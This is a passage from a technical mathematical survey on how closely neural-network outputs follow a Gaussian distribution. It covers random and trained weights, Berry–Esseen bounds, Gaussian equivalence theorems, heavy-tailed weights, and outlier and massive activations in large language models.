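The constant model shows that the converse fails, and deep ReLU networks come close to that model. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two independent inputs with random $\pm1$ entries. The average of $f(x)f(x')$ over weights and inputs equals the variance across networks of a network's mean output. In high dimension $x$ and $x'$ are nearly perpendicular, so for a wide critical ReLU network this variance is the total variance times the limiting correlation between outputs at perpendicular inputs. The table lists this correlation, which is the share of the pooled law's variance that lies between networks. It also lists the standard deviation, over networks,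 of the fraction of inputs with a positive output. This standard deviation is at most 0.5, the value when each network's output has the same sign on all inputs.

| Hidden layers | Share of variance between networks | Standard deviation of the positive fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.49 |

The output of a sufficiently wide ReLU network of depth 100 can therefore be nearly Gaussian over random weights, even though each individual network is almost constant over these inputs.

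### What a bound for two inputs adds

A random-weight bound for pairs of inputs does constrain most individual networks. Let $F_\theta(t)$ be the fraction of inputs on which the network with weights $\theta$ outputs at most $t$. Its variance over networks is

$$\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(F_\theta(t)\big)=P\big(f(x)\le t,\;f(x')\le t\big)-P\big(f(x)\le t\big)^2,$$

where the probabilities are over the weights and both inputs. The event on the right is convex, so the $1/n$ theorem of Celli and Peccati for vectors lets us replace the two outputs by a Gaussian pair at a cost of order $1/n$.

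For tanh without biases, perpendicular inputs have uncorrelated outputs at every depth. The correlation between random inputs is of order $1/\sqrt{n_0}$ and averages to zero, so it adds only order $1/n_0$ to the variance. So for most random tanh networks of a fixed depth, $F_\theta(t)$ at any given threshold is within order $1/\sqrt n+1/\sqrt{n_0}$ of its Gaussian value. For ReLU, the outputs at several independent inputs behave like one shared Gaussian plus independent Gaussian terms. The output of a typical wide ReLU network is therefore nearly Gaussian around a mean that differs from network to network.

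This argument needs inputs that have similar lengths and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and many real data sets do not meet these conditions. It also applies only to most draws of random weights, so to analyze a given set of weights, we have to start from the weights themselves.

### The Berry–Esseen bound for one neuron

A neuron of the first layer computes $z=\sum_i w_i x_i$ before its activation. Now the weights are constants and the inputs are random. If the $x_i$ are independent with mean zero and variance one, the Berry–Esseen theorem for summands of different sizes gives

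$$d_K\Big(\frac{z}{\|w\|},G\Big)\le0.5583\;\frac{\sum_i|w_i|^3\,\mathbb{E}|x_i|^3}{\|w\|^3}.$$

The theorem makes no assumption about where the weights come from, so they may be trained. For $\pm1$ inputs the absolute third moments are 1, and the bound depends only on the ratio $\sum_i|w_i|^3/\|w\|^3$. This ratio is smallest when all weights have equal size, where it is $1/\sqrt{n_0}$. If one weight accounts for half of the squared norm, the ratio stays above 0.35 at any input dimension. The next section discusses this problem.

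For 4,096 weights whose sizes are spread like Gaussian draws, the average of $|w|^3$ is 1.596 times the cube of the standard deviation, so the ratio is $1.596/64\approx0.025$ and the bound is about 0.014. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 would take about 7,900 inputs.

The true error is far smaller. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2023), in *Asymptotic Expansions and two-sided Bounds in Randomized Central Limit Theorems*, give a corrected distribution function for typical weights and independent, identically distributed inputs without skew:

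$$\Phi(x)-\frac{\mathbb{E}[x_1^4]-3}{8(n_0+2)}\,(x^3-3x)\,\varphi(x),$$

where $\Phi$ is the Gaussian distribution function. The remaining error is of order $n_0^{-3/2}$ on average over directions. For $\pm1$ inputs the fourth moment is 1, and the correction is at most 0.000034 at 4,096 inputs. The Berry–Esseen bound is about 400 times larger.

For $\pm1$ inputs, the bound even ranks weight vectors in the wrong order. The table compares three vectors of 4,096 weights.

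| Weights | Berry–Esseen bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| All of equal size | 0.0087 | 0.0062 |
| Alternating sizes 1 and $\sqrt2$ | 0.0091 | at least 0.00016 |
| Sizes spread like Gaussian draws | 0.0139 | about 0.00003 |

Equal weights give the smallest bound but by far the largest error, because the weighted sum is then a sum of coin tosses, whose values lie on a grid. The same is true of a network with two-valued weights and two-valued inputs.

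### Why most directions reach $1/n_0$

Typical weights give an error of order $1/n_0$ even when the inputs are skewed. Klartag and Sodin (2010), in *Variations on the Berry-Esseen theorem*, proved this for independent inputs with mean zero, variance one and finite fourth moments. Choose the direction of $w$ uniformly at random. Except for a fraction $\rho$ of directions, the probability of every interval is within

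$$C\log^2(1/\rho)\;\frac{1}{n_0}\cdot\frac1{n_0}\sum_i\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$$

of its Gaussian value. Lowering the excluded fraction from 10 percent to one in a million multiplies the bound by about 36.

The proof uses the characteristic function, the average of $e^{-i\xi z}$, for $z$ scaled to variance one. For independent inputs it is a product with one factor per input. Write $\theta=w/\|w\|$. At low frequencies $\xi$, the logarithm of the product is

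$$-\frac{\xi^2}2+\frac{i\xi^3}6\sum_i\theta_i^3\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^3]+O\Big(\xi^4\sum_i\theta_i^4\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^4]\Big).$$

The first term is the Gaussian one. The third-order term contains $\theta_i^3$ with its sign, whereas the Berry–Esseen bound contains $|\theta_i|^3$. When the signs are random, the terms in the signed sum largely cancel, which reduces the sum from order $1/\sqrt{n_0}$ to order $1/n_0$. The fourth-order term is also of order $1/n_0$.

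Suppose each input is a binary feature that is present 10 percent of the time, standardised to mean zero and variance one. Its skewness is 2.67. With 4,096 Gaussian-like weights of random sign, the skewness typically contributes an error of about 0.0002. Making all the weights positive without changing their sizes raises this error to 0.0044. The Berry–Esseen bound is 0.038 in both cases.

Giving the weights random signs is not enough to obtain an error of order $1/n_0$. For $\pm1$ inputs, flipping the sign of a weight does not change the distribution of its term, so equal weights with random signs still produce a coin-toss sum. Proving an error of order $1/n_0$ requires control of the sum's characteristic function up to frequencies of order $n_0$. For equal weights and $\pm1$ inputs, this function is $\cos(\xi/\sqrt{n_0})^{n_0}$, which returns to absolute value 1 at $\xi=\pi\sqrt{n_0}$,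 well inside that range. When the weights have irregular sizes, the individual cosines do not all return to absolute value 1 at the same frequency, and their product stays small.

For identically distributed inputs, Klartag and Sodin reduce this to conditions on a single vector $\theta$: the sums $|\sum_i\theta_i^3|$ and $\sum_i\theta_i^4$ must be of order $1/n_0$, and the multiples $\xi\theta$ must stay away from vectors of whole numbers. The direction proportional to $(1,\sqrt2,-1,-\sqrt2,1,\sqrt2,\dots)$ meets these conditions. For $\pm1$ inputs, its weighted sum splits into two coin-toss sums on grids whose spacings differ by the irrational factor $\sqrt2$, so the most likely value has probability about $4/(\pi n_0)$, compared with $0.80/\sqrt{n_0}$ for equal weights. One could check the same conditions for a neuron of a trained network, but the theorem leaves its constant unspecified,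 so among these results only the Berry–Esseen bound gives a numerical error bound for a given neuron.

### Dependent inputs and later layers

Pixels and words are not independent, and neither are the neurons of a hidden layer, because they all depend on the same input. Theorems for dependent summands replace independence with conditions on the whole vector, and they again hold for most directions. Let $X$ be the vector of the $n$ neuron values in some hidden layer after the activation, with its mean over the inputs subtracted and then rescaled so that $\mathbb{E}|X|^2=n$. The readout is $\theta\cdot X$, where $\theta$ is a random unit vector.

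The readout's distribution, averaged over $\theta$, is that of the product of $\sqrt n\,\theta_1$ and $|X|/\sqrt n$. The first factor is nearly a standard Gaussian in high dimension and is independent of the second. The product has the same structure $\sqrt A\,N$ as in the earlier sections, but the random variance $A=|X|^2/n$ now depends on the input instead of the weights. Bobkov and colleagues explain that the average distribution is close to a standard Gaussian exactly when $|X|$ is nearly the same for almost all inputs.

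Individual directions need a second condition. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2017), in *Berry-Esseen Bounds for typical weighted sums*, prove that the average Kolmogorov distance over directions is at most

$$c\,\big(M_2^2+\sigma_2\big)\frac{\log n}{\sqrt n},\qquad \sigma_2=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big||X|^2-n\big|}{\sqrt n},$$

where $M_2^2$ is the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of $X$. The theorem assumes nothing about how the earlier layers got their weights, so it covers the hidden layers of a trained deep network, as long as the readout is random. Both quantities can be estimated from data. If a single direction carries a fixed share of the layer's variance, $M_2^2$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound is useless.

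The rate $1/\sqrt n$ is sharp up to logarithms, even for uncorrelated summands. For example, let the coordinates of $X$ be $\sqrt2\cos(kt)$ and $\sqrt2\sin(kt)$ for $k=1,\dots,n/2$, with $t$ uniform on a circle. They are uncorrelated and $|X|^2=n$, but they are all functions of $t$. If the frequencies $k$ are instead integers that grow geometrically, the typical error falls to at most order $(\log n)/n$.

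A Poincaré inequality also gives this faster rate. It requires that, for some constant $\lambda_1>0$, $\lambda_1\operatorname{Var}(u(X))\le\mathbb{E}|\nabla u(X)|^2$ for every smooth function $u$. Bobkov, Chistyakov and Götze (2020) show in *Poincaré Inequalities and Normal Approximation for Weighted Sums* that if the coordinates are also uncorrelated with variance one, the average distance is at most a constant times $(\log n)/(\lambda_1 n)$.

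If the input is Gaussian and the map from the input to the hidden layer stretches distances by at most a factor $\ell$, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality and the chain rule imply that the hidden layer satisfies a Poincaré inequality with $\lambda_1=1/\ell^2$. Every ReLU or tanh network has such a finite $\ell$. A linear change of coordinates makes the neurons uncorrelated, but it also divides $\lambda_1^{-1}=\ell^2$ by the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The bound is therefore weak when neurons are nearly redundant, and it fails when they are exactly redundant.

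*Revisiting the Bobkov-Chistyakov-Götze theorem on approximately Gaussian marginals* (Klartag, 2026) removes the logarithm for log-concave distributions, whose density is $e^{-V}$ for a convex function $V$. Uniform distributions on convex bodies are examples. If the coordinates have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, at least 90 percent of directions have a Kolmogorov error of at most $C/n$, and no better rate is possible in general. The proof uses recent results that limit dependence in this class. The variance of $|X|^2$ is at most $8n$, and the squares of all $n^3$ third moments $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_jX_k]$ sum to at most $4n$, so most of these moments must be tiny. The theorem suits a first layer with dependent inputs, but it does not cover the hidden values of a ReLU network, which have no density because each neuron can be exactly zero with positive probability.

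Every hidden layer has readout directions with clearly non-Gaussian outputs, such as the direction that selects a single ReLU neuron. The theorems show that such directions are rare, but training does not choose the readout at random, so the direction that solves a task may be one of them.

### Gaussian equivalence for a trained readout

Gaussian equivalence theorems cover a trained readout on top of one random hidden layer. In this random feature model, the weights of the $n$ hidden neurons are fixed random unit vectors $w_j$, and training on $N$ examples changes only the readout. The theorems state that the training and test errors stay the same in the limit if the neuron values and the quantities that determine the labels are replaced by a Gaussian vector with the same means and covariances.

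According to *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Goldt and colleagues were among the first to observe the equivalence. Hu and Lu, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, proved it for convex losses when $n$, $N$ and the input dimension $n_0$ grow in proportion. Their proof uses the Lindeberg exchange and compares the readouts trained with and without a given example.

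In this regime the equivalent model is simple. For Gaussian inputs, a ReLU neuron behaves like

$$0.40+0.50\,(w_j\cdot g)+0.30\,g_j^*,$$

where $g$ is a Gaussian input and the $g_j^*$ are independent Gaussian noise. The linear part of ReLU survives, and everything nonlinear acts as noise. The network can therefore learn only a linear function of its input, and its output on new inputs is nearly Gaussian.

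Unlike the bounds in the earlier sections, these theorems are limit statements about training and test errors. Wen and colleagues state the equivalence as a difference that tends to zero, without an explicit bound at a given width.

### When equivalence fails

With more neurons and more data, the network can learn nonlinear functions, and the equivalence can break. Wen and colleagues let $n$ and $N$ grow like $n_0^2$. Their simplest example uses all products of two inputs as features, so the output is a quadratic form

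$$f(x)=\frac{x^\top Bx-\operatorname{Tr}B}{\sqrt2}.$$

For Gaussian inputs, a quadratic form with variance 1 is nearly Gaussian exactly when every eigenvalue of $B$ is small, because it is then a sum of many small independent terms.

A quadratic form has $n_0(n_0+1)/2$ coefficients, so a number of examples proportional to $n_0$ cannot determine it, whereas a number proportional to $n_0^2$ can. Suppose that the label depends only on one direction $u$, through $\big((u\cdot x)^2-1\big)/\sqrt2$. The trained matrix is then $\alpha\,uu^\top$ plus a remainder with small eigenvalues, and the output behaves like

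$$\alpha\,\frac{\kappa^2-1}{\sqrt2}+\text{Gaussian noise},\qquad \kappa=u\cdot x.$$

If the network learns the target perfectly, the noise vanishes and the output cannot fall below $-0.71$. A standard Gaussian falls below this value with probability 0.24, so the Kolmogorov distance between the output and the Gaussian is at least 0.24 in any dimension.

Simulations show the same effect with random neurons. Wen and colleagues trained the readout of 1,250 neurons with activation $t^2$ on 2,500 examples in 50 dimensions, using squared loss. The histogram of outputs on test data was nearly Gaussian when the label was a polynomial with random coefficients, but clearly non-Gaussian when the label depended on a single direction.

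A second experiment, with ReLU neurons and 1,250 examples, compared test errors. The Gaussian model predicted them correctly for both kinds of label when the training and test losses were both squared errors. For the single-direction label, it failed when either loss was of another type, such as the fraction of misclassified inputs. With squared losses, the errors in this setting depend only on means and covariances, which the Gaussian model matches by construction, so predicting the squared error correctly is not evidence that the outputs are Gaussian.

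Wen and colleagues repair this failure by keeping $\kappa$ as it is and replacing only the rest of each neuron's value by a Gaussian. They prove that this conditional model gives the correct training and test errors. The proof requires a polynomial activation whose linear part shrinks slowly as $n_0$ grows, but the predictions also match the simulations with ReLU. If the label does not depend on any single direction in this way, the conditional model reduces to the plain Gaussian one.

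Clustered inputs can cause a different failure, in which a single Gaussian with the same overall covariance predicts the errors incorrectly. According to the literature review by Wen and colleagues, this happens if the true labelling direction correlates with the cluster structure or if the clusters have different covariances. Using a separate Gaussian for each cluster corrects the predictions in some of these cases but not all.

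### Trained hidden layers

Even one large gradient step on the hidden layer can create a shared direction of this kind. The following calculation is heuristic. Take a ReLU network with Gaussian inputs and readout weights $a_j/n$, where each $a_j$ is a random sign, so the initial output is small. Let the label have mean zero and depend only on $\kappa=u\cdot x$, with a nonzero correlation between the two. In high dimension, the gradient for neuron $j$ then points almost exactly along $a_ju$. Choose the step size so that each weight vector becomes $w_j+a_ju$. The neuron now receives

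$$w_j\cdot x+a_j\,\kappa .$$

Before the step, different neurons received nearly independent sums. After it, all of them contain the same variable $\kappa$ at full strength.

The effect on the output depends on the readout. With the original readout, the output of a wide network is $\kappa/2$, which is still Gaussian. If later training changes all the readout weights to $1/n$, the output becomes

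$$\varphi(\kappa)+\kappa\big(\Phi(\kappa)-\tfrac12\big),$$

a U-shaped function of $\kappa$ with minimum 0.399. The output then has mean 0.564 and standard deviation 0.20. A Gaussian with these values falls below 0.399 with probability 0.21, while the network's output almost never does. The Kolmogorov distance is therefore about 0.21, and adding neurons does not reduce it.

There appears to be no theorem that bounds the distance between a Gaussian and the output distribution of a deep network under random inputs when all its layers are trained. The typical-direction theorems apply to networks with trained hidden layers only if the readout is random. The equivalence theorems assume a random hidden layer, although the readout can be trained. Wu and colleagues study deep networks with fixed weights, but their guarantees hold on average over random weights.

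No theorem can guarantee a nearly Gaussian output for every trained network, because training can produce an output that is far from Gaussian. A network of any width that perfectly labels two equally common classes as $+1$ and $-1$ has an output at Kolmogorov distance 0.34 from the standard Gaussian. A theorem about trained networks would have to restrict what the network has learned or, as the conditional model of Wen and colleagues does, separate the learned directions from the rest before applying a Gaussian approximation.

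## Heavy-tailed weights and outlier activations

A sum of $n$ independent terms is nearly Gaussian for large $n$ only if no single term dominates it. Heavy-tailed weights take very large values relatively often, and their effect on the sum depends on their moments. If their variance is infinite, the limit is not Gaussian. If the variance is finite but the third absolute moment is infinite, the limit is Gaussian, but the error can shrink more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. If all moments are finite but some are very large, the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate holds, but the constant can be too large for the bound to be useful at realistic widths.

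### Infinite variance gives a stable limit

A symmetric stable variable $S$ with index $\alpha$ has characteristic function $\mathbb{E}[e^{itS}]=e^{-|st|^\alpha}$ for some scale $s$. It is Gaussian when $\alpha=2$ and Cauchy when $\alpha=1$. For $\alpha<2$ the tail probability falls only like $x^{-\alpha}$, so the variance is infinite. A sum of $n$ independent copies has the same distribution as $n^{1/\alpha}$ times one copy, so a network with such weights must divide its sums by $n^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $\sqrt n$.

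With this scaling, Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2022), in *Deep Stable neural networks*, prove that the outputs at any finite list of inputs converge to a jointly stable vector as all hidden widths grow together. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) gives the same kind of limit for weights that need not be exactly stable, only in the domain of attraction of a symmetric stable law, which roughly means that their tails fall like $x^{-\alpha}$.

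The conditional variance $A$ shows why the limit is not Gaussian. A symmetric stable variable has the same distribution as $\sqrt T\,N$, where $N$ is a standard Gaussian and $T$ is an independent positive variable with infinite mean. Given the hidden layers and the $T$ of each weight, the output is Gaussian with variance $A$. But $A$ is now a sum of terms with infinite mean, so a few large terms dominate it and it stays random at every width.

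Suppose that $n$ hidden neurons all have absolute value 1 and their outgoing weights are standard Cauchy variables divided by $n$. The output is then a standard Cauchy variable at every width, so its absolute value exceeds 1 half the time. In a wide network, the probability that at least one weight exceeds 1 in absolute value is 47 percent. The Kolmogorov distance from the output to the nearest centred Gaussian is about 0.058 at any width.

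The limit theorem requires an activation that grows more slowly than a linear function, which allows tanh but not ReLU. The scale of the output depends on the average of $|\sigma(z_j)|^\alpha$ over the neurons. For ReLU with stable $z_j$, $|\sigma(z_j)|^\alpha$ has infinite mean and its average grows like $\log n$, so the scaling $n^{1/\alpha}$ is not enough.

For bounded, strictly monotone activations, Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti also bound the largest gap between the output's density, given the earlier layers, and the limiting density. With $k$ inputs and $L$ hidden layers, the gap shrinks faster than $n^{-\delta}$ for every

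$$\delta<\frac12\Big(1+\frac{2k}\alpha\Big)^{-(L-1)} .$$

For $\alpha=1.5$ and one input, the exponent is 0.5 with one hidden layer, 0.21 with two, and 0.09 with three. With ten inputs and two hidden layers, it is 0.035. If the widths instead go to infinity one layer at a time, every exponent below 0.5 is allowed at any depth.

The slow rate comes from how the proof passes a bound on densities from one layer to the next. It multiplies the largest density gap by the volume of a ball in $k$ dimensions and adds the probability outside the ball. Balancing these two terms weakens the bound by a power of $n$ at each layer. For one input, a more direct argument avoids this. Given the layer below, each neuron is a standard stable variable times a scale, and the mean of $|\sigma(z_j)|^\alpha$ is a smooth function of that scale as long as the scale stays away from zero. An error in the scale therefore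 grows by at most a constant factor per layer, and each layer adds new noise of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the exponent should be 0.5 at every fixed depth.

### Finite variance with an infinite third moment

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be independent with the same distribution, mean zero and variance one, and suppose that $\mathbb{E}|X_1|^{2+\delta}$ is finite for some $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The classical extension of the Berry–Esseen theorem is

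$$d_K\Big(\frac{X_1+\dots+X_n}{\sqrt n},\,G\Big)\le C\,\frac{\mathbb{E}|X_1|^{2+\delta}}{n^{\delta/2}} .$$

With $\delta=1$ this is the usual theorem. Halving the bound requires 4 times as many terms at $\delta=1$, 16 times as many at $\delta=0.5$ and about a million times as many at $\delta=0.1$.

A bound that Louis Chen and Qi-Man Shao proved in 2001 with Stein's method gives this result in one line. For independent terms $Y_i$ with mean zero and total variance 1, the Kolmogorov distance is at most

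$$4.1\sum_i\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[Y_i^2\,1_{|Y_i|>1}\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[|Y_i|^3\,1_{|Y_i|\le1}\big]\Big).$$

The third moment now covers only small values, so it is always finite. Since $y^2\le|y|^{2+\delta}$ when $|y|>1$ and $|y|^3\le|y|^{2+\delta}$ when $|y|\le1$, the sum is at most $\sum_i\mathbb{E}|Y_i|^{2+\delta}$. Setting $Y_i=X_i/\sqrt n$ gives the rate $n^{-\delta/2}$ with $C=4.1$.

The rate can be this slow, for example in the earlier ReLU network with one hidden layer when the last layer's weights follow a Student $t$ distribution scaled to variance 1. An expansion of the characteristic function gives the leading error.

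| Last-layer weights | Leading Kolmogorov error | At width 1,000 | Width for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $0.34/n$ | 0.00034 | 340 |
| Student $t$, 3 degrees of freedom | $0.25/\sqrt n$ | 0.0078 | 62,000 |
| Student $t$, 2.5 degrees of freedom | $0.13/n^{1/4}$ | 0.023 | 280 million |

All three weight distributions are symmetric, so skewness has no effect. The theorems that give rates for general weights in deep networks all assume at least a finite third moment and do not cover the last two rows.

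### Finite moments with a useless constant

Let each $X_i$ have a random sign and a log-normal absolute value $e^{2N}$, where $N$ is a standard Gaussian. All moments of $X_i$ are finite, but after standardisation the third absolute moment is $e^6\approx403$, and the Berry–Esseen bound is about $189/\sqrt n$. This bound falls below 1 at about 36,000 terms and reaches 0.01 at about 360 million.

The sum is far from its Gaussian limit at ordinary widths. The median of $|X_i|$ is 1, but half of the variance comes from magnitudes above $e^8\approx3{,}000$, which have probability 0.00003. In 88 percent of sums of 4,096 terms, no such value appears.

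### A trained network has only one set of weights

Moment conditions apply to the distribution from which weights are drawn. The histogram of entries in a single trained weight matrix is not such a distribution, and the entries' sample variance is finite even if the histogram looks like a power law. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) also notes that training makes the entries strongly correlated. Much of the evidence for heavy tails in trained networks concerns the spectra of weight matrices, which need not resemble the histograms of their entries. For example, a rank-one matrix with all entries $\pm1$ has one very large singular value but no large entry.

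With fixed weights and random inputs, large weights affect the Berry–Esseen bound for one neuron through the ratio $\sum_i|w_i|^3/\|w\|^3$. If one weight accounts for 10 percent of the squared norm, it alone contributes $0.1^{3/2}\approx0.032$ to the ratio, so for inputs with variance 1 the bound stays above 0.0177 at every width.

The true error may also have a positive limit. Let the input on the large weight be $\pm1$, and let the other weights be small and numerous. The standardised sum then approaches

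$$\sqrt{0.1}\,x_1+\sqrt{0.9}\,N,$$

an equal mixture of two Gaussians with means $\pm0.32$. The sum never becomes Gaussian, but the Kolmogorov distance is only about 0.0005, some 35 times less than the smallest possible bound.

| Share of the squared norm in one weight | Smallest possible Berry–Esseen bound | True error in the wide limit, $\pm1$ input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.0005 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.022 |
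| 90% | 0.48 | 0.16 |

The error depends on the input as well as the weight. A Gaussian input on the large weight causes no error. If the input is a standardised binary feature that is present 1 percent of the time, a weight with 10 percent of the squared norm produces an error of 0.014, nearly 30 times the error for a $\pm1$ input.

### Weight tails in language models

In most weight matrices of large language models, the bulk of the entries looks Gaussian. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) fits a Weibull distribution to the middle 80 percent of the absolute weights in each matrix of 12 open models from seven families. The fitted shape parameter is about 1.20 for Gaussian weights and lower for more spread-out distributions. In the feed-forward layers, the median for each model lies between 1.186 and 1.204. The query and key matrices,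 which determine how strongly one part of a text attends to another, are further from Gaussian. Their medians are 1.10 to 1.16 in the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen models and 0.76 to 0.99 in the two OLMo models, with a minimum of 0.25 in one layer of OLMo-2-7B.

The fit leaves out the largest weights. For eight of the models, Ding separately divides the largest absolute weight in each block of layers by the 99th percentile. Millions of Gaussian weights would give a ratio slightly above 2. The table shows three models and adds a rough estimate of the largest weight's share of one neuron's squared norm. The estimate assumes that the neuron has 4,096 incoming weights and that the others are Gaussian with the typical size for the block.

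| Model | Ratio, median block | Ratio, most extreme block | Implied share of squared norm | Highest excess kurtosis of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 8.6 | 31.4 | 11% to 62% | 28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.3 | 40.4 | 33% to 73% | 14.5 |
| OLMo-1-7B | 27.7 | 107.2 | 55% to 95% | 446 |

A weight with 10 percent of the squared norm is therefore realistic, but only for a few neurons. A block of a model this size has roughly 200 million weights, and Ding finds only a handful that separate from the bulk. The excess kurtosis in the last column, which is the fourth cumulant divided by the squared variance, is computed over the whole block. Two blocks with the same excess kurtosis can differ greatly in how many neurons have a dominant weight, so we have to compute the ratio for each neuron separately.

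These large weights appear during training. In Pythia-70m, Ding finds none after one step. The largest weight is 9.8 times the 99th percentile after 5,000 steps and 14.3 times after 143,000 steps.

### Outlier activations

An activation can dominate a sum in the same way as a weight. For independent inputs, the fourth cumulants $\kappa_4$ of the terms add up, and the excess kurtosis of the sum is

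$$\frac{\sum_i w_i^4\,\kappa_4(x_i)}{\big(\sum_i w_i^2\operatorname{Var}(x_i)\big)^2}.$$

If each of the $n$ inputs has variance 1 and excess kurtosis $\kappa$, their weighted sum has excess kurtosis $\kappa/n$ with equal weights and $3\kappa/n$ with Gaussian-like weights. For a binary feature that is present 1 percent of the time, $\kappa$ is 95. With 4,096 such features and Gaussian-like weights, the sum has an excess kurtosis of 0.07. But if one weight accounts for 10 percent of the squared norm, its term alone adds $0.1^2\times95=0.95$.

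Moderately heavy tails among the weights change little. If a neuron's weights have excess kurtosis $e$, its output has excess kurtosis $(3+e)\kappa/n$ instead of $3\kappa/n$. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026) track the excess kurtosis of the weights during training. It levels off above 2 in Qwen3-1.7B and near 1.1 in a model with linear attention, which omits the softmax step. If a neuron's own weights had an excess kurtosis of 2, the output's would be $5\kappa/n$.

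The $\kappa$ in this formula measures one coordinate over many inputs. Published kurtosis values are often computed differently. Dong and colleagues, for instance, pool all coordinates of an activation tensor. Suppose that 4,095 coordinates are independent standard Gaussians and one coordinate always equals 100. The pooled excess kurtosis is about 2,060, yet every weighted sum of the coordinates is exactly Gaussian, because the constant coordinate only shifts the mean.

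### Shared outliers break independence

If outliers occur in many coordinates at once, the formula for independent inputs no longer applies. Let every coordinate contain the same rare feature $s$,

$$x_i=\sqrt{0.1}\,s+\sqrt{0.9}\,e_i,$$

where $s$ is the standardised 1 percent feature and the $e_i$ are independent standard Gaussians. Each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of 0.95. If the coordinates were independent, a sum of 4,096 of them with Gaussian-like weights would have an excess kurtosis of 0.0007. Because they share $s$, the sum has an excess kurtosis of about 0.95 when $s$ contributes a tenth of its variance, which is the average share for weights with random signs. If all the weights are equal and positive, $s$ contributes 99.8 percent of the variance, and the sum is almost a binary variable.

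Language models can have dominant directions of this kind. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions account for 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of models with very large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. Models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of directions. The bound of Bobkov and colleagues for typical readouts gives no information when a single direction is this dominant.

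### How large activations get

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token by a vector of activations. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 27 open models on 5,000 texts averaging about 3,900 tokens and recorded the largest absolute activation, or peak. The median in the table is over the coordinates of the vector that contains the peak.

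| Model | Largest activation | Median in the same vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31 |

In 20 of the 24 models in Chen and colleagues' main analysis, some activation is larger than 100 and also more than 1,000 times the median of its vector, a common definition of a massive activation. In 22 of the 24, the largest activation is in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to. The residual stream's maximum jumps in an early or middle layer of the Qwen2.5 models and then stays high, while in the Gemma models it grows gradually with depth. The first two models in the table are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks. Their peaks are 14 and 23 times lower than those of similarly sized models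 without experts, but the comparison covers only two pairs, and the models in each pair may also differ in how they were trained.

Massive activations occur at very few positions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as a few coordinates at a single token position that hardly change from one input to another. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes them as implicit bias terms, and distinguishes them from outlier features, which stay in one coordinate across many tokens. When the text is random but the position is fixed, a massive activation is therefore nearly constant and shifts only the mean of the activation distribution, but when the position is also random, it appears as a rare, enormous value.

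For example, let 4,096 coordinates be independent with variance 1, except that one of them equals 8,000 at the first token of every 4,096-token text. A sum with weights $\pm1$ has a standard deviation of 64 at the other tokens, but 140 over all tokens. Its excess kurtosis is about 2,600, and its Kolmogorov distance to the Gaussian with the same mean and variance is about 0.18. Normalisation removes most of this effect. Many models divide each vector by its root mean square before passing it to a layer, which reduces the 8,000 to 64, or one standard deviation of the sum at the other tokens.

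### Training changes that reduce outliers

Large models can be trained without outlier activations. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. With the standard optimizer Adam, the excess kurtosis of the activations was 1,819. It fell to 0.04 when they replaced Adam with Muon, which does not rescale each parameter separately, gave each normalisation layer one shared scale, and added a learned matrix next to the embeddings. Muon alone left it at 1,575, and Muon with only one of the other two changes left it at 67 or 703, depending on the change. The full method added about 2 percent to the training time and also kept the model free of outliers over a trillion tokens.

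Another approach changes the attention layers, which often direct much of their attention to the first token. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the output of each attention head by a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the model predicted text slightly better. A static gate, which does not depend on the input, reduced the largest activation only to 471. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) also finds that input-dependent gates nearly eliminate massive activations while static gates do not. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports reductions from gating in Pythia-410M and a Qwen model with a billion parameters.

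Two methods for training in 8-bit arithmetic have a similar effect. *μnit Scaling* (2025) trains models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and finds no outliers in the inputs to their attention and feed-forward blocks, whereas standard training produces them. In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025), a modified architecture keeps activation kurtosis orders of magnitude below that of a Llama baseline during training on 420 billion tokens.

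*Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) tests whether massive activations arise because the residual stream has to hold both intermediate results and the final answer. Models with 160 and 290 million parameters were given a separate, protected channel for the answer, but the massive activations reappeared inside that channel.

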